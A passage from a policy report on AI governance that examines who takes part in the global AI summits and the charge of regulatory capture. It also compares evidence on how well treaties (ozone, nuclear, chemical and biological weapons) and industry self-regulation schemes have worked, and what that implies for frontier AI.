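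| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | More than 90 countries signed the declaration | Civil society ran official sessions; the public could attend |

The British government kept the Bletchley summit small. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, wanted a tightly focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, more than the number of companies, but only one of the 46 was African. The list includes no trade union. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

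More than 100 organisations and experts protested in a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak before the summit. They included Amnesty International and union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers. The signatories called Bletchley a "closed door event", according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed even though both were on the guest list, so exclusion was not the only complaint. The signatories also thought the agenda concentrated on remote dangers and neglected present ones, such as algorithms that fire workers.

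Guests had no say in the text, because only governments signed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that Seoul followed the same format. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration there, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign it.

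France consulted far more widely before the Paris summit. More than 11,000 citizens and organisations sent in views, according to the think tank Renaissance Numérique. They asked for stronger multi-stakeholder governance and clear standards for fair AI that outsiders could audit. China signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

India went further by putting civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, nevertheless found that at summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, hosts increasingly invited civil society groups to speak but largely kept them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. On the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives in New Delhi, the organisers did not admit civil society at all.

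Hickok and colleagues work for organisations that want more influence for civil society, and they ran a side event in New Delhi. They do not count how many of the campaigners' proposals governments accepted. But the hosts' own accounts describe no summit at which campaigners had a vote.

A memo by Velasco and colleagues suggests two tracks of talks, which would formalise a division between countries. The first, on the governance of advanced AI, would be for 15 leading countries and the EU, with the main AI companies as members or observers. The second would include more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest. No country in Africa or Latin America is on the list for the first track, so countries there could discuss the benefits of AI but would have no say over limits on the models that might harm them. Velasco and colleagues defend the smaller group as more likely to reach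 concrete agreements. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a seat.

### Developers' plans and the charge of capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call industry participation an important part of policymaking but warn that it can lead to regulatory capture. They define capture as an outcome in which rules put private gain ahead of public welfare. By that definition, a company's support for a rule does not prove capture, which depends on whom the rule protects and whom it burdens.

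The leading developers disagree about what they want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them.

| Company | Check before release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a dangerous model | Yes, possibly with auditors assigned at random |
| OpenAI | The existing US testing centre; no stated view on whether it could block a release | Yes, under state laws |
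| Google | Developers certify themselves to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Yes, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | None; the government sees partly trained models instead | Not mentioned |

Google's plan is the most vulnerable to regulatory capture, because companies would pay for their regulator and certify their own models. Meta's plan would leave each company free to release what it likes. Anthropic would accept much stronger outside control and also suggests a treaty with China to slow AI that improves itself. These differences make it unlikely that the companies share a plan to weaken regulation. But most of the new powers would go to American bodies, and people elsewhere would have no direct say in them.

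Three of the five companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also considered writing standards together. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were planning an authority based on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. They would have an obvious conflict of interest if they wrote standards that their smaller rivals had to follow.

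Companies also dominate the newest UN body on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched its AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. The list of 44 founding members that IT Edge News published contains:

- 27 people from companies and investment firms, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia;
- 8 from governments, half of them African;
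- 6 from intergovernmental organisations;
- 2 from non-profits and 1 from an industry association.

The AI for Good Global Commission's member list names no university, trade union or human rights group, though the commission says more members will join. More than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU to include civil society and academics, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). The commission's *About the Commission* describes its job as examining questions and issuing "calls to action", so its corporate members cannot write binding rules, but they can still influence which problems governments discuss.

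Opponents of regulation also make the charge of capture. Amodei proposed in November that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block a model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that firms that make small custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs that large companies can.

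Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. A law could avoid this problem by covering only frontier developers, the companies Amodei has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and customise. Exempting small developers would protect competition but leave some of the risk uncovered.

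In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different conflict of interest. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown that could preserve its lead.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. From 9 December 2026, strict EU rules will let courts hold companies liable for harm from defective products, including software. Liability gives injured people a direct role that neither an industry standard nor a treaty normally offers. But they can sue only after the harm has happened, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

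Those who want to include developers reply that rules written without them may not work. Velasco and colleagues think that excluding companies would strengthen states' role but could make discussions less technical and the results less practical. For example, a legal limit on a test score would mean little without a fixed testing method, as the safety institutes' first joint test showed, although the institutes rather than developers discovered this.

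Developers are harder to replace as a source of information about what a new training method can do or how much a safeguard slows a product down. Officials can ask them for that information without letting them draft the rule. If officials publish the developers' comments and explain which ones they accepted, outsiders can look for signs of regulatory capture.

### Equal votes and unequal power

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as that of the United States. The Assembly could therefore appoint its scientific panel on AI despite American opposition. But the same majority could not impose a treaty on American developers without American consent.

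Most countries have no frontier developer or advanced chip factory, so they can offer little restraint in exchange for technology or money. A treaty on training could work without many of them. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would start with only the United States and China. Consensus rules, like those in the talks on autonomous weapons, give even a small state a veto, but a government that depends on a larger one for aid or chips may hesitate to use it.

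States that negotiate a treaty also have more influence than those that join later. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention were African, so an African government that wanted to join would have to accept the finished text.

Negotiators also often work in private, where they can make concessions without immediate criticism at home. In early 2023, at the request of the United States, the governments negotiating the convention moved the drafting into a group open only to potential parties. Civil society and industry observers could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but they could not watch the bargaining that produced those drafts. The treaty talks thus had a similar weakness to the summits, because campaigners could join the discussion but had no part in the decisions.

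People can have unequal influence over a treaty even when states have equal votes. A government that has never faced a free election casts the same vote as a democracy, and an elected government may put its own AI companies ahead of the people they harm. In many democracies, parliament must approve a treaty before ratification, so elected representatives can block it, whereas no legislature voted on the White House accord of September 2026. However, a parliament usually has to accept or reject a treaty as a whole, so it cannot amend a bad clause.

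### What poorer countries want, and what they have received

Hickok and colleagues use the term "Global Majority" for the regions, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where more than 80% of the world's people live. Governments there often want computing power, skills and AI that works in local languages. The New Delhi declaration reflected these priorities by supporting wider access to AI resources and locally relevant innovation. Hickok and colleagues warn that without more autonomy these countries may end up "renting Big Tech's models".

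Campaigners from the same countries often have other priorities. In October 2026, 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, most of them from the Global Majority, signed an open letter asking for oversight based on human rights. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three other letters, including the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by employees of AI companies. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped produce the October letter, found that all four groups of signatories worried about the pace of AI and wanted independent oversight. Relatively few people signed more than one letter.

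This difference matters for treaties because only governments decide on them. The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue revealed a similar split over whether capacity or safety should come first. If a treaty gave a poor country's government cheap computing power and the police used it to watch journalists, the treaty might satisfy the country's ministers but not its journalists.

The UN has given poorer countries the most seats. Far more of them attended its Global Dialogue than belong to the network of safety institutes, whose only African member is Kenya. Poorer countries had little influence over the agenda of the AI summits until India hosted, and they may lose some of that influence when Switzerland hosts in 2027.

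No forum has yet given them much computing power. The UN's agreements and the New Delhi declaration are not binding, and Hickok and colleagues found no system for tracking whether governments and companies keep the promises they make at summits. The Council of Europe's convention regulates how its parties use AI but does not guarantee access to it. Open-weight models have probably widened access more than any of these agreements, but companies can stop releasing them at any time, and running them still requires computing power.

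### Does wider participation change the outcome?

The summits' subjects changed as more people took part. Bletchley concentrated on the safety of frontier AI, Paris added jobs and culture, and New Delhi emphasised access. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus largely followed the host's priorities. The new participants may therefore not have caused the change. India, for example, might have chosen access even if no campaigner had attended.

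The summit results do not show that wider participation produces stronger commitments. The most specific company promises in the series, on safety frameworks, came from the relatively small Seoul summit, while the much larger New Delhi summit produced a voluntary declaration. This fits the view that small groups agree more easily, but the series is too short to prove it, and Seoul's hosts cared more about frontier safety than later hosts did. Several companies have since weakened the promises they made in Seoul.

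Tracking individual proposals from submission to the final text would give better evidence of who gets a say. Hickok and colleagues found that the summits have no standard way to receive and combine contributions, so nobody can tell what became of most of the 11,000 responses to the Paris consultation. A host could easily fix this by publishing each draft with the reasons for any changes.

The safety institutes' multilingual tests are a clearer example. Speakers of Japanese and Telugu caught grading errors that other testers would have missed. Wider participation changed the result because these speakers knew something the others did not, and because the organisers had given them the power to correct it.

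## How well have treaties worked in other fields?

Treaties on trade and finance have the best measured results. In most other fields, researchers struggle to detect an average effect, although some treaties, such as the ozone treaty, coincided with large improvements. How much of the improvement those treaties caused depends on what states and companies would have done without them.

### What 224 studies found

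Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Canada, led the broadest review of the evidence, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team went through 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

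The studies measured different things, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty seems to cut pollution by 6% and the standard error is 2%, Z is 3. If the standard error is 6%, Z is 1. Z-statistics put the results on one scale, but they measure how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was.

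*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, covers six policy areas and finds measurable progress towards the treaties' aims only in trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Child labour, for example, tended to rise in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

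Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on oversight and reporting and has no sanctions, so these findings are a reason to expect little from it.

Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations, possibly because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy everyone. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert group cites the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel, the WTO and the World Health Organization as models for AI. Of these four, Hoffman's data best support the WTO.

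The review does not prove that most treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many of the world's more than 250,000 treaties too little to demonstrate a benefit. An average can also hide individual successes. The result on enforcement is a correlation, and governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are.

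Treaties' effects were largest in studies that looked at the moment of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaty entered into force. Hoffman's team infers that negotiating and signing a treaty changes governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Another possible explanation is that governments sign after they have already decided to change.

### Promises that are easy to keep

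That second reading is an example of a selection problem, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain in detail in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering a "managerial" school of researchers, who had found that states usually keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. These researchers blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and recommended help and discussion instead of punishment.

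Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the recommendation. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

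Governments also choose what they promise. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 American-Soviet treaty, had little depth. It reduced the number of launchers but allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%, which closely matched what both had planned.

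Their mathematical model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating:

- A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut.
- Even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

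The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is directly relevant to AI. A treaty that required companies to run tests they already run would need almost no enforcement, while one that stopped them from training their next AI model would need a lot, and the threat to end the treaty might not be enough.

From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The new rule was both easier to check and costlier to break, so it is unclear from this case which change mattered more.

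Besides enforcement, changes in technology, prices and ideas can make deep cooperation possible. Downs and colleagues concede that such changes have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The ozone treaty shows how much a change in technology can help.

### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Four things made the agreement easier to keep and strengthen.

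Relatively few companies made CFCs. When the American manufacturer DuPont called the world's producers together in 1972 to discuss environmental effects, 19 companies set up a joint body. The largest producers could also develop and sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so free-riders risked losing both supplies and customers.

Governments could also tighten the limits quickly. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adjust the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. The change binds every party without new ratification. In 1990 governments used this power to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

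Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. According to *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), a briefing from the environmental campaign group EIA, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013 without the Montreal Protocol. That estimate depends on assumptions about what companies would have emitted without the treaty.

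The best rival explanation is that emissions would have fallen without the treaty. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and cite two economic analyses that found the treaty added little to what producers were willing to do voluntarily. The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, supports this view. Growers had no equally cheap substitute for it, and governments delayed its phase-out.

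However, the treaty may have caused cuts even before it was ratified, because a company that expects a ban has a reason to invest in substitutes early. The rival explanation also fits the first, modest cuts better than the complete phase-out that followed.

Another advantage of the treaty is that CFCs can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But detection does not always lead to action. EIA reports that in late 2025 governments failed to agree on how to deal with emissions from chemicals that factories use as raw materials, mainly because India and Saudi Arabia were opposed.

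### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. Five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The other members promise never to seek nuclear weapons and admit IAEA inspectors. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

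In the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's first 50 years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That is a good compliance record, but a country with no interest in nuclear weapons could sign and comply without changing its behavior.

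CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to measure the difference. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures.

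The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members. If the comparison is fair, the treaty reduced the yearly risk by more than four fifths.

The comparison may credit the treaty with a difference that already existed, because governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Two countries could look alike in the data although one privately wanted a bomb and the other did not, and the one that wanted a bomb would be more likely to stay out of the treaty. CSIS notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. It regards the study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but not as proof of causation.

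A treaty can also bind a government that did not choose it. Leaders with no interest in nuclear weapons may join, and their successors may want such weapons. To build them, the new government would have to expel or deceive inspectors, and either could alert other countries. The treaty can therefore constrain a country even if joining it changed nothing at first.

### Chemical and biological weapons

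Two treaties that ban whole classes of weapons differ mainly in how states check compliance. According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, an arms agreement may depend on the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection, and the response.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both military and commercial sites. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed everything it had declared, but its compliance was poor because it finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

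The United States might have destroyed most of these weapons without the convention. In 1985, Congress ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile, and in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stockpiles. The convention's inspections made a clearer difference, because they gave other countries a reason to believe that the weapons were gone.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop Syria from carrying out chemical attacks. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Detection worked, but the response was slow and weak. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, four years after some of those attacks.

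The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so complying required little change. The Soviet Union also joined, but secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. This is a clear example of the selection problem, since the United States complied after it had already given up the weapons, and the treaty did not stop a state that still wanted them. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

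Nevertheless, *Our WMD treaties are working* counts both conventions among the agreements that have curbed the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction, though it finds that some had more impact than others. Few states have openly used either kind of weapon in recent decades, but armies may also have avoided them because they are hard to control on a battlefield.

The contrast does not prove that inspections made the chemical treaty more successful, because biological weapons are also easier to hide. Making chemical weapons for a war takes tonnes of particular ingredients and large plants, while a biological programme can use small quantities and the same equipment as a vaccine maker. This also makes it harder to design an inspectorate for biological weapons.

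### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers? | Yes | Yes | No, many chemical plants | No, many laboratories | Yes, for now |
| Visible inputs or traces? | Yes, gases in the air | Yes, nuclear material and plants | Partly | Hardly | Large data centres, but not small ones |
| Substitutes? | Yes, for most uses | Allies' protection, for some states | Other weapons | Other weapons | For some dangerous abilities, but not for a lead |
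| Civilian value? | High, but replaceable | High for reactors, none for bombs | High for many ingredients | High for research and equipment | Very high, from the same models |
| Slow change? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers, since only a few companies develop frontier models or make the chips they need. Restricting chip sales to countries outside a treaty could work like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, although China is building its own chip industry. Unlike CFCs, however, a trained model is easy for anyone to download and copy once its weights are public. Hatz notes in the 2025 review of the nuclear analogy that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

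The inputs are visible only at a large scale. Inspectors can find a big data centre, but chips do not give off radiation, and no air sample can reveal a secret training run. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, arguing that checking AI could become no harder than some nuclear problems inspectors have handled, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. The tanker case supports concentrating on chips, because officials had more success with equipment they could inspect than with conduct at sea.

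Whether AI developers would have a substitute to sell depends on what an AI treaty forbids. If it banned only models that help people make biological weapons, a developer could remove that ability and still sell a useful product, much as DuPont could sell another coolant. If it banned all models above a certain level of capability, the developer would have nothing equivalent to sell. The narrower ban would therefore create conditions closer to those that helped the Montreal Protocol.

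A broad ban sacrifices more when a technology has valuable civilian uses. Governments could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but a single AI model may both write harmless software and find ways to attack it. According to Hatz, work on a 1987 missile treaty concludes that inspectors need technical ways to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. With general-purpose AI models, the only difference may be how someone uses them.

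AI differs most from the successful cases in how fast it changes. As training methods improve, a secret project would need fewer chips each year. A treaty on AI training might therefore start out like the chemical convention, with large sites to inspect, and become more like the biological one. Majority votes like the Montreal Protocol's could lower a limit quickly, but they would not help inspectors find smaller sites. Falling costs have weakened controls before. By 1996, Downs and colleagues saw signs that the nuclear regime was weakening because the relative cost of nuclear weapons had declined.

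Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even though nuclear institutions would not transfer directly to AI. The analogy supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works reviewed recommend combining functions from several institutions rather than copying any one. Nuclear history is also a single case, which limits how much anyone can learn from it.

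In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and others, in a study reviewed by Hatz, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in joint restraint.

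## How well have self-regulation and multi-stakeholder bodies worked in other fields?

Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. American chemical companies that joined their industry's main self-regulation programme did not cut pollution faster than companies outside it. Nuclear operators who inspected one another's plants seem to have done much better. Networks of regulators have spread common rules for banks and share trading, though some members took years to adopt them. The internet's technical bodies have kept a worldwide network running for decades.

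### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

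The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the pollution code by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of sanctions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another. AI companies also ran into antitrust limits when they discussed a joint slowdown.

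King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with US government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these facilities, and 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's weighted total from its size and sector, and tracked whether the facility moved above or below the prediction over time.

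Members polluted more than similar firms at the start and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' improvement, but weaker reason to believe it slowed them down.

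The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement accelerated after 1990, but only among companies that were not members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning critics' attention towards these companies. If so, it reduced pollution by non-members, and that reduction would make the programme look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

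They attribute the poor results to two familiar problems. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they are more likely to join ("adverse selection"). Once they join, they can benefit from the label without doing the work, because nobody checks ("moral hazard").

The programme may have worked better against accidents, which King and Lenox did not study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by more than two thirds. An explosion damages the company's plant and injures its workers, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so a company has its own reasons to follow a code on accidents even if nobody enforces it. An AI developer has a similar incentive to protect its model from theft, but not to withhold a profitable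 model that could harm other people.

The industry later made the scheme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping to improve the programme.

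### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO's success as surprising. The title refers to the operators' shared fate, since another serious accident could have turned the public against every nuclear plant.

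INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade, which the public does not see. Chief executives discuss the grades among themselves, and a plant's grade affects its insurance costs. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists these grades and costs among the reasons INPO works, along with its narrow focus on nuclear safety and its independence from its members.

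Pressure from other operators was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was at fault, and the top executives left. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because INPO could bring it in if a company ignored the inspectors.

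| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | Every company running a US nuclear plant |
| Who checked? | Each company checked itself | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities |
| Who saw the results? | The trade association | Other chief executives; the regulator in serious cases |
| Cost of a bad result | Offers of help; expulsion in theory | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible shutdown |
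| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because states regulated electricity prices |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. King later listed similar features that successful programmes share, including pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The economists Wolak and Taylor also credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

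The two schemes differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference mattered. INPO's effect is also hard to measure because every operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement attributed to INPO may be due to those rules. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submits for review under an international nuclear safety treaty.

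Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation on all. But they compete much harder than electricity companies did in the 1980s, when a utility could usually recover the cost of safety from its customers. There is also no regulator ready to shut down a developer that ignores the auditors it hires under the White House accord.

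### Multi-stakeholder initiatives

Responsible Care and INPO are industry bodies. Adding campaigners to a scheme's board might provide the independent scrutiny that Responsible Care lacked. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (MSI Integrity, 2020) examines 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, on subjects from palm oil to online freedom of expression. MSI Integrity, which grew out of a Harvard human rights clinic, spent ten years on the research.

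Nearly all of the initiatives that disclosed their board members had both companies and civil society groups on their boards. Only 13% included the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers, and none gave those people a majority. Campaign groups often lacked the money and staff to keep up with technical meetings, and needed companies' votes to pass reforms.

Enforcement was weak in most cases. More than half of the initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and of the 27 that did, only seven published the outcomes of particular cases. MSI Integrity cites factories that burned down or collapsed after auditors visited them. It concludes that these initiatives are useful for learning and building trust, but that governments should not rely on them to protect human rights.

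The evidence for this conclusion is mostly about procedures. An initiative with poor complaint rules could still have improved working conditions, and MSI Integrity did not compare companies inside the initiatives with similar ones outside. But the initiatives themselves offered little evidence of their impact. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people concerned. Many reported how many factories they had audited, which reflects a scheme's size more than its impact.

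Partnerships between governments, companies and charities have had similar difficulties. The UN registered about 340 of them around its 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that after more than five years, 211 were inactive, had produced nothing measurable, or were doing things unrelated to their stated goals. The activities of the other 129, or 38%, matched their promises.

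Many of the partnerships had barely existed. Only 30% appeared to have staff, and only 15% mentioned a budget plan. Governments and international organisations led most of them, so business influence does not explain the failures. Pattberg and Widerberg recommend precise goals, steady funding, professional management and regular monitoring. Their figures measure only activity, and a partnership could do everything it promised without reducing poverty or pollution.

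They name the vaccine alliance GAVI and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) as two highly effective exceptions. GAVI is an unusual partnership because it has large sums of money to spend on vaccines. The FSC is a closer model for an AI standard because it writes rules and certifies companies that follow them.

### Does forest certification protect forests?

Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. Its members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests, each with a third of the votes, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. Independent auditors check forests against the FSC's standards, and owners who pass may sell their timber with the FSC label.

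Well-managed forests are the cheapest to certify, so studies of certification have the same selection problem as studies of treaties. The better studies therefore compare changes in certified forests with changes in similar uncertified ones.

In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) estimated that certifying logging areas in Indonesian Borneo reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Villages near certified areas also had less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections. However, certified areas had more small gaps in the forest than they would have had without certification.

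Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) used a similar method for Mexico in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* and found no detectable effect. The owners may have been certified because they were already looking after their forests. MSI Integrity also describes outside research on forestry and farming schemes as mixed and inconclusive, so Pattberg and Widerberg's praise for the FSC looks too generous, at least on deforestation.

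The FSC also affects only producers who want its label. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, while most deforestation happens in the tropics, often to clear land for cattle or crops. A farmer who burns a forest to plant soybeans has no timber to certify. A developer with no interest in safety-conscious customers could likewise ignore a voluntary AI label.

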